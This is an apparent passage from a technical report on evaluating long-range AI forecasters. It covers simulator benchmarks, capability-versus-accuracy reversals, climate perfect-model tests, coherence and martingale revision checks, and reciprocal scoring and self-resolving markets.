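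Nine models with complete results had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The score at 210 turns is worse than always saying 50%. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors. There is no useful human baseline yet. Ten people answered 24 of the questions about numbers, and their combined forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges.

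A simulator can also show what would have happened under different conditions. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and ran the altered games forward. All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, but they could still do badly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 without the change of government to 0.360 with it.

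The benchmark currently scores each forecast against a single continuation of the game. Lee and colleagues propose adding many runs of each game later.

### Where more capable models did worse

A companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), compared up to 29 language models on these games and on other data. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, so the newest systems of late 2026 are missing. The study ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.

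For each future number, a model gave five values, called quantiles. The outcome should have a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance, respectively, of falling below them. The penalty for the 90% value is a tenth of the gap between it and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine tenths if the outcome is higher. Suppose one model's 90% value for daily infections is 1,000 and another's is 100,000. If the outcome is 100, the penalties are 90 and 9,990.

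The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines such penalties over the whole distribution. It equals the sum of the Brier scores for the question "Will the number exceed X?" over every possible X.

To find out what kind of series was hard for language models to forecast, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. Infections grew exponentially at first. Between 10 and 89 days after the forecast date, a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control test, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop.

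The table shows the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their accuracy ranking. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate.

| Data | Horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy games | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
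| Simulated straight-line growth | 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

More capable models did better at short horizons, with correlations of +0.67 for the games at 30 turns and +0.64 for measles at two weeks. The reversal at longer horizons came from the top of the forecast distribution. For game quantities that could collapse, the correlation for the 90% value fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for the 10% value barely changed. More capable models remained better at forecasting the number of technologies, which a civilisation can't lose.

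The intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of models, but not how much they depend on the choice of games. With only 11 games, a few wars could affect many of the answers.

The measles data are the best real-world evidence because Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate records, whereas they chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that growth had ended. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no clear relationship (+0.14, p = 0.50).

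### Whether overconfidence in growth explains the result

Merrill and colleagues argue that more capable models recognise exponential growth more accurately but rely too heavily on it continuing. Their experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 supports part of this. They tested a smaller and a larger version, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The four models continued 100 simulated epidemics. At 210 days, the smaller model's median error rose from 190 before that training to 230 after it, and the larger model's rose from 680 to 23,000. On straight-line series, all four median errors were between 5 and 7.

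Knowing what the data represented didn't reliably improve the forecasts. When asked, four models correctly identified the economic crisis in 46 of 48 answers about the hyperinflations, but naming the country and period didn't improve the correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though the models may have remembered the pandemic. For measles, identifying the data as being about a communicable disease changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

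The calibration figures fit the overconfidence account less well. For measles at 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the models' 90% values, when only 10% should have been. The more capable models set higher values and came closer to the correct share. Merrill and colleagues say these high values added more error in the common, routine seasons than they removed in severe ones. But with 79% of outcomes above the 90% values, overshooting can't have been the usual error. A minority of enormous overshoots probably explains more of the result. Five models had average errors of more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while some of the best models had average errors of about 400 at 16 weeks.

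Scores based on case counts penalize such overestimates of growth more than underestimates, as Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Suppose two forecasters misjudge an epidemic's daily growth rate by one percentage point in opposite directions. After 210 days, the error in cases of the one who was too high is about eight times the other's, since e^(0.01 × 210) ≈ 8.2. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on that scale, the rankings changed and missed downturns were penalized less.

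Merrill and colleagues don't appear to report their main results on a logarithmic scale, and their straight-line control can't rule out this explanation, because errors in a straight line don't multiply the same way. They consider the heavy penalty appropriate, and it may be for a hospital deciding how many beds to buy. Someone who wants to know which model describes epidemics best might prefer the logarithmic scale.

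A fair test would also include epidemics that are never brought under control. Every simulated epidemic here had an intervention within 89 days of the forecast date, so expecting rapid growth to continue could score well at the shorter horizons but never at the longest ones. If infections in the example of the two 90% values had instead reached 50,000, the penalties would have been 44,100 for the lower value and 5,000 for the higher one. The higher value is therefore the better choice if that outcome has more than about a 20% chance and the only alternative is 100 infections. The Ebola Forecasting Challenge of 2015 included both kinds of epidemic, according to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*. Interventions controlled three of its four simulated outbreaks, while the fourth remained uncontrolled despite a temporary downturn.

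Scoring the forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions reverses the result. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same game forecasts into probabilities that each number would exceed its median outcome, the more capable models did better (+0.50). For measles, they did better at all nine thresholds tested, which covered most of the range of actual outcomes. Since CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, the more capable models must have scored worse mainly at extreme thresholds, by giving too much probability to huge numbers. Tests made up of yes-or-no questions, such as ForecastBench, would miss this fault. Anyone using an AI forecast of something that grows exponentially should therefore check its highest values against known limits, such as population size.

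### One climate model's future as the test

Climate scientists use a similar method, called a perfect-model experiment. They treat a physics-based climate model as if it were the real world, train a machine-learning program on the model's simulated past, and test the program on the model's simulated future.

*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 versions of programs that turn coarse weather maps into detailed local ones. The programs learned from a regional climate model's simulation of 1961–1980 and then had to reproduce its simulation of 2041–2060. In the regional model, the hottest day of the year warmed by about 2.3 °C in the Alps and New Zealand and 2.7 °C in southern Africa, but most programs predicted only 1.5 to 2.0 °C. Rainfall on the wettest day rose by 7% in the Alps and 18% in the other two regions, but most programs predicted 2% to 8%.

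These programs had an easier task than forecasting, because they were given the coarse weather maps for 2041–2060, which already included the large-scale warming. Even so, they underestimated its local effects. When Rampal and colleagues also trained them on 2080–2099, most came within 0.3 °C on the hottest day, because 2041–2060 now lay between two training periods. Without that extra training, the programs that best reproduced past temperatures left out of training were often not the best on future ones.

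These climate projections were too low, whereas the worst language-model forecasts extended growth much too far. Lowering every long-range forecast would therefore make the climate projections worse.

A program could also succeed on one climate model by luck. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) provides data from three models, which eventually warm by about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2 °C when carbon dioxide doubles. A program that assumed a typical amount of warming would fail on at least one of them, but only the test on the model that warms most is compulsory.

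*GCMagicc v1* (2026) uses the spread of errors from such tests to set the uncertainty range around its real-world warming projection. Its developers retrained their program on each climate model's past in turn and compared the program's predicted warming by 2100 with the warming in that model. A developer of AI forecasters could do the same with several simulated economies or political systems, but the range would be too narrow if all the simulations left out the same risk.

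### When the real world has different rules

A simulator contains only the possibilities its designers included. In Freeciv, a civilisation can discover currency or the republic, but it can't invent a technology that isn't in the game. A forecaster could learn how these games usually go without getting better at anticipating new weapons or institutions. Lee and colleagues also warn that skill against computer players with fixed rules may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

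Some evidence links performance in these games to real forecasting. Across 30 models, rankings on the games' yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. But models that are better at most tasks would tend to do better on both, and ForecastBench has no results beyond a year to compare with the longest simulated horizons. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes it as uncertain whether skill in simulated worlds transfers to the real one.

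Failures in a simulator can still be informative. If a model's forecasts overshoot wildly whenever simulated exponential growth ends, that is a reason to distrust its forecasts of a real boom that might end. The simulator can't show how likely the boom is to end, because its designers chose how often that happens. That evidence has to come from real cases. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* tests forecasting methods on many simulated outbreaks, because a single epidemic offers too little data to tell the methods apart, and also on real mpox data from five cities. Each real forecast covered about four weeks, so the outcomes were already available. Far fewer real cases are available for testing 25-year forecasts.

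## Checks on coherence and on how forecasts are revised

Every test so far has needed a real or simulated outcome, but some errors can be found without one. If an AI system gives an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and a 15% chance by 2040, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Anyone can look for such contradictions today, however distant the dates. Researchers can also check how a system revises its forecasts as news arrives, because a rational forecaster's revisions follow a simple mathematical rule.

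### How yearly risks add up

People often misjudge how fast risk builds up, and a language model trained on their writing may do the same. If an event has probability *f* in each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

Tetlock and colleagues used this formula to judge their forecasters' consistency. In their example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly figures gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low. The error from adding is easy to miss at short horizons, because over a decade it gives 10% instead of 9.6%.

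But a forecaster can have good reasons to depart from the formula. For example, it might think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Its forecast for next year would then be 1%, but its forecast for the century would be 47%, the average of 9.5% and 85%. These forecasts are coherent because each year without the event would make the lower risk more plausible. A tester should therefore ask why a forecast departs from the formula, and count only violations of rules that have no exceptions as errors.

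### How an inconsistency becomes a sure loss

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested two OpenAI models on rules like these, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. The sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of pairs for GPT-4 and 53% for GPT-3.5. The models also forecast quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, for five dates between 2025 and 2040. GPT-4's forecasts were badly out of order in 16% of these series.

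GPT-4's highest rate of serious violations, 59%, was on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. This rate isn't comparable with the others because the researchers took the square root of the gap on this check. A gap of four points between the two sides of the rule was therefore enough to count as serious, while the check on an event and its opposite required a gap of 20 points.

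To compare violations of different rules, researchers need a common unit, such as money. If a forecaster gives an event and its opposite 60% each and will trade at those prices, a bettor can sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with each bet paying one dollar if it wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out one dollar whether or not the event happens. With the forecasts of 20% by 2030 and 15% by 2040, the bettor sells the 2030 bet for 20 cents and buys the 2040 bet for 15. If the event happens by 2030, the two payouts cancel out and the bettor keeps five cents. If it happens in the 2030s, the bettor gains another dollar.

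The bettor could increase these profits without limit by betting more, so a score has to limit the stakes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let an imaginary bettor replace each forecast *f* with a new value *p*. The bettor receives the improvement in the logarithmic score, which is ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it doesn't. The size of the inconsistency is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

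Take a forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The bettor changes these to *p* and 1 − *p*, and earns

ln(*p*/0.5) + ln(*p*/0.4) if the event happens,

ln((1 − *p*)/0.5) + ln((1 − *p*)/0.6) if it doesn't.

The worse of the two results is best when they are equal, which happens at *p* ≈ 0.449, and the guaranteed profit is then about 0.01. For any forecasts *a* and *b* of an event and its opposite, the same steps give

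profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. If the forecasts are 1% for a catastrophe and 89% for no catastrophe, their sum is also ten points off 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as large. This sensitivity is useful for long-range risks, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

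Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, and counted a forecaster as failing a check if the guaranteed profit was 0.01 or more. They then measured how the size of forecasters' inconsistencies correlated with their Brier scores on two sets of questions that settled in the summer of 2024, one from forecasting platforms and one written from news articles. The table gives results for six of the checks, with failure rates for OpenAI's o1-mini on the platform questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

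| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the answer unchanged | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" fits the separate chances of A and B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
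| The chance of A is the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely B is | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The multiplication rule in the fifth row tracked accuracy best, possibly because it is harder to pass by accident. A program that always answers 50% passes the checks on opposites, rewording and weighted averages, but it fails the multiplication rule because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

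These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so almost any test of ability would show some link with accuracy. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only slightly below the combined figures in the table. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the answers lie from what random sampling would produce, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of forecasters, and the highest of 40 separate correlations will be partly due to chance.

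The questions also settled within months, so the results can't show whether consistency predicts accuracy over decades. Paleka and colleagues published another 3,000 checks on questions that settle in 2028, which will extend the comparison to about four years.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If it did, the case for the checks would be stronger. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the bettor's corrected values. This made the model more consistent on the rule they had corrected, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering, its serious failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

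### Results for newer systems

Newer models still make inconsistent forecasts. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to a small Qwen model before and after training it to forecast. Average inconsistency fell by 15%, but inconsistency between forecasts for a question and its opposite rose by 46%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. The results probably differ because its checks compared possible outcomes of a single event, which a model can consider together, while Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately.

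People who use AI forecasts usually ask related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) studied a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, another model wrote related questions, such as the opposite question and versions with stricter or looser thresholds. The probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%. The average squared error in these sums was 0.047, as large as if every pair had missed 100% by about 22 percentage points.

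Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. Inconsistencies fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model wasn't given the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Finding a contradiction can therefore lead to a better forecast if it prompts a second look at the evidence. But the training also rewarded accuracy directly, so consistency may not account for all of the gain.

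The alternatives they tried show that consistency and accuracy are only loosely connected, so choosing a method by consistency alone can mean rejecting the most accurate one. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score the most, by 6.6%, even though it left more than half of the inconsistency between alternative outcomes in place.

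### How far a forecast should move

A rational forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise. If a system forecasts 30% today, and the information it already has gives good reason to expect a forecast of 40% next month, it should forecast 40% now. Mathematicians call a series a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one.

This limits how much a forecast should move. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* the next one, so that the expected value E[*q*] equals *p*. The expected squared revision is

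E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − 2*p*E[*q*] + *p*² = E[*q*²] − *p*².

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. Its expected fall is

*p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)] = *p* − *p*² − E[*q*] + E[*q*²] = E[*q*²] − *p*².

The two are equal at every step, so they are also equal over any number of steps. A forecast that starts at 30% should therefore have an expected total movement of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by the time the question settles, whether the news arrives all at once or over 30 years.

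For example, let the forecast move first to 50% or 10%, with equal chances, and then to the outcome.

| Path | Chance | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% → 100% | 25% | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |
| 30% → 50% → 0% | 25% | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |
| 30% → 10% → 100% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 30% → 10% → 0% | 45% | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |

The average, weighted by the chances, is 0.21. If a system swung between 30% and 50% with each year's headlines, its squared changes would add up to 0.40 in ten years, nearly twice that average, and it might still be no more certain of the answer.

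A tester can make this comparison before any outcomes are known, by adding up the squared revisions so far over many open questions and comparing the total with the fall in *p*(1 − *p*) so far. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed this test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* and applied it to about 3,400 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved about 5% too much, and a computer program's forecasts of baseball games moved about 7% too little. Too much movement usually means that a forecaster overreacts to news or neglects earlier information, while too little suggests that it underreacts or stays too close to its first forecast.

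He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models for the second fault. They had another model rate each model's opinion at the start and end of its reasoning, then measured whether the starting opinion predicted the change. A score of 0.1 would mean that a model starting at 80% typically rose by three points more than one starting at 50%. The models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, and forecasting was one of the subjects where they did so most. Higher Martingale scores also went with worse Brier scores. These revisions took place within a single answer, so they may be weak evidence of how a system would respond to years of news.

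Revising a forecast during research can still improve it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities that an AI system recorded as it worked on 229 ForecastBench questions. The system's average Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, with little change in the last quarter of the work. Higher confidence didn't always bring better forecasts.

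### How many forecast paths the test needs

The path of a single forecast is rarely enough to show that a forecaster revises too much or too little. A rational forecaster starting at 30% has less than a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 4.2, but reaching that level takes more than a hundred swings of 20 points. Too little movement is even harder to establish, because a rational forecast can move towards the right answer in tiny steps.

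For a test on many paths, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a combined movement of at least 3. That takes about 15 questions if every forecast starts at 30% and is followed until its question is resolved, or about 150 if every forecast starts at 2%. Questions with distant dates contribute less while they are still open. A 30% forecast that loses a tenth of its uncertainty in the first year has an expected movement of only 0.021, so a one-year record would need more than 140 such questions to reach the minimum.

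A test that meets the minimum is valid but not necessarily powerful. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster that treated each piece of news as 20% stronger evidence than it was failed the test 10% of the time with 10 paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. If that pattern continues, detecting such a forecaster 80% of the time would take about 150 paths. The paths also have to be largely independent, like the questions in any test of accuracy.

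Random variation between runs is a particular problem with language models. If each answer has an independent error with variance σ², every revision adds 2σ² to the expected movement. Even a σ of five percentage points adds about 0.6 over ten years of monthly revisions, nearly three times the 0.21 allowed for a 30% forecast. Averaging five runs at each date, as Murphy's system does, would cut the added movement to 0.12.

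*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) instead corrects both He and colleagues' score and the movement test for sampling errors. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids them by calculating a model's probabilities directly from its internal numbers, which outsiders can't do for most commercial systems.

A tester can also check revisions without waiting for news, by asking the system today how its forecast would change if certain events happened. For example, a system might give a Mars landing by 2040 a 30% chance, rising to 50% if a certain rocket succeeds by 2030 and falling to 10% if the rocket fails. These answers are consistent only if the system gives the rocket a 50% chance of success. o1-mini failed this test, the weighted-average check in the earlier table, 47% of the time. The check takes minutes, but its results had almost no correlation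 with accuracy.

### Forecasts of quantities

Similar rules apply to forecasts of numbers, such as economic growth. Less is known about the distant future, so long-range forecasts should stay closer to the average. For a rational forecaster in a stable economy,

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + average squared error.

If yearly growth has a variance of 4 and one-year forecasts that don't treat noise as information have a variance of 1, the average squared error of those forecasts is 3. Ten-year forecasts of the same kind can't have smaller average errors, so their variance can't exceed 1. A system whose ten-year forecasts vary more from year to year than its one-year forecasts must therefore be treating noise as information.

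Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turned this and related rules into statistical tests, several of which can be run without knowing the outcomes. When they applied these tests to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, they found faults that standard tests often missed.

The safest comparison is between forecasts of the same years made at different horizons, because the economy may become calmer or more volatile over time. For an AI system, that means waiting nine years between its ten-year forecast and its one-year forecast of the same number.

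### When the model changes between dates

No AI model is likely to stay in service for those nine years. If a company's 2026 model gives an event 30% and its 2028 model gives it 50%, the change may reflect two years of news, a different way of judging the same evidence, or both. The martingale rule applies to a single forecaster that learns over time, so a large change in the forecast when one model replaces another doesn't show that either was irrational.

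The company can separate the two causes by running both models on the day of the upgrade with the same information. If the old model now gives 34%, news accounts for four points of the change and the switch of model for the other 16. Only the four-point revision belongs in the movement test. The 16-point gap is also useful, because it shows how much a forecast for 2050 depends on the model version.

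This test divides a long forecast into short pieces, each covering the year or two that a model was in use. Little uncertainty disappears in that time, so the test needs many more questions. Keeping old models running would lengthen the pieces.

If upgrades tend to move forecasts in the same direction, however, users can adjust for it. For example, if each new version has given some kind of event a higher probability than the last, and the newer versions have proved more accurate, users have reason to raise the current forecast before the next upgrade.

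### A coherent forecaster that is badly wrong

Suppose a system puts the risk of a war between great powers at 0.1% a year, when the true risk is 2%. At the end of 2026 it gives a 2.4% chance of such a war by the end of 2050, when the correct figure is 38%. Its probabilities for war and peace add up to 100%, its forecasts rise with each later deadline, and it compounds the yearly risk correctly. As peaceful years pass, it lowers its forecast smoothly, reaching 1.4% after ten. There is an 82% chance that those ten years pass without a war, in which case checking the system's logic and revisions would not reveal the mistake.

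Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't detect a forecaster who reasons correctly from a wrong picture of the world, at least until the outcome is known. Patton and Timmermann give a more extreme example, in which ideal forecasts of an invented series of numbers would pass their test of forecast variances even if presented as forecasts of a real economy.

A failed coherence check proves that at least one forecast is wrong and sets a minimum for the total error. If a system gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the errors in the two forecasts must total at least ten percentage points, but the check doesn't show how much of that error is in each.

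Failing a set of checks can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 90% of accurate forecasters and 60% of inaccurate ones pass. For a system with an even chance of being accurate, failing lowers that chance to 20%, while passing raises it only to 60%. If developers add a step that removes contradictions from every answer, as Yuan and colleagues' simpler alternatives did, nearly all inaccurate systems will pass too, and passing will be almost no evidence of accuracy.

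## Scoring a forecast against other forecasts and early signs

Coherence checks can't measure accuracy, so a tester who can't wait decades for the outcome needs something else to score forecasts against. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, including the answers of skilled forecasters and the outcomes of events that are due sooner. ForecastBench, for example, provisionally scores forecasts against the crowd's. Such scores are only as reliable as the link between the substitute and the actual outcome. For AI forecasters, that link can be weaker than it looks because models tend to make the same mistakes.

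### Predicting another group's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared error of that prediction grows. If someone predicts 8% and the other group's median is 5%, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009. The organisers can calculate the penalty the same day, even for a question about 2100.

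Honest forecasts should score well because the other group is also trying to work out the truth, so the best guess at its answer is usually the best guess at the truth. But people could also agree on an answer that took little work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win.

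The method can also pull people away from what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate is *t*, the forecaster expects the other group to say *m*, and α and π are the weights the forecaster puts on being right and on winning the prize. In Karger, Monrad and colleagues' model, the best report is

*f* = (α*t* + π*m*) ÷ (α + π).

A forecaster who sees no reason for the others to be biased expects their forecast, *m*, to equal her own belief, *t*, and so reports *t*. But if she believes the answer is 10%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 5.5%. A larger prize encourages more work, but it also moves her forecast closer to 4%.

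Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose choosing a reference group so good that nobody has reason to expect it to be biased. Large teams that share information also help with evidence that only one person has found. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI model would not have independent chances, because they tend to search in similar ways.

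### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win a prize for forecasts close to the outcomes, and others for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win a prize by lottery, regardless of their accuracy. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean. More negative values are better.

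| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the lottery group. On all five percentiles combined, the people scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). But this measure is poor because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so someone who gave the same number for all five percentiles would often beat someone who gave an honest range.

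The experiment shows that people will work as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to match the actual outcomes, but it can't show that a panel's forecasts about 2100 are worth matching. Its superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, whereas a panel forecasting 2100 has no outcome to be scored against, and neither do the people trying to match it.

A second study shows that two groups can agree and both be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual total was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but about 317,000 people had died that year by late September.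 In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

### Reciprocal scores and existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global disasters. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. Hadshar and the Institute compared the fifth of each group who had the best reciprocal scores to the whole group. The table shows median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2100. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

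| Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88, 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best scores | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 30, 29 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best scores | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict events well, these figures support the lower estimates of risk. There is some evidence for this link at short range. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that scores for predicting others' forecasts identify good forecasters almost as well as scores based on real outcomes do. Hadshar notes that nobody knows whether this is also true at long range.

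The superforecasters' scores could also reflect familiarity with one another rather than better judgment. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and those who do this will score well if their own view is common. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake about other people would lower their scores even if they were right about AI.

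A language model could get an excellent reciprocal score by having read what forecasters usually say. The tournament's results are public, so a later model can repeat the superforecasters' 0.38% without making a forecast of its own. A fair test would need a new panel whose answers stayed secret until the model had replied, and even then the model might score well by imitating forecasters without being good at forecasting.

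### Markets that settle on their own last report

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, the general name for paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest form pays two people for agreeing, which makes them hold back what only they know. Suppose two people think an invention has an even chance of existing by 2050, and each privately reads one report of a kind that is right 80% of the time. Anyone whose report says "yes" should now believe 80%. But there is a 32% chance that the other person's report said "no", which would put that person at 20%. The other person's expected forecast is therefore

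0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 61%,

and someone paid to match it should say 61% instead of 80%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid this by having people report one after another. Each person sees the earlier reports, adds their own evidence and gives a new probability. After every report the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The last report, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome, and someone who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* earns

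*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

If *r* were 1 or 0, this would be the ordinary improvement in the logarithmic score. The last few people receive a flat fee, because there are too few later reports to check theirs against. Nobody knows in advance who those people will be. If the last four get the fee and the organisers want about 20 scored reports, the chance of closing after each report is 1 in 24, and everyone has an 84% chance of being scored.

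The gap of several reports matters because people can influence those who report after them. Suppose the market is at 50% and a trader has weak evidence that justifies 60%. The trader could pretend to have stronger evidence and report 80%. If the last person believes this and adds only one new piece of evidence, which is of a kind that is right 80% of the time, the trader earns 0.119 on average by exaggerating and 0.020 by reporting honestly. If the last report draws on four new pieces of evidence, the trader loses 0.002 on average by exaggerating and still earns 0.020 by reporting honestly. With enough later evidence, the last report becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth.

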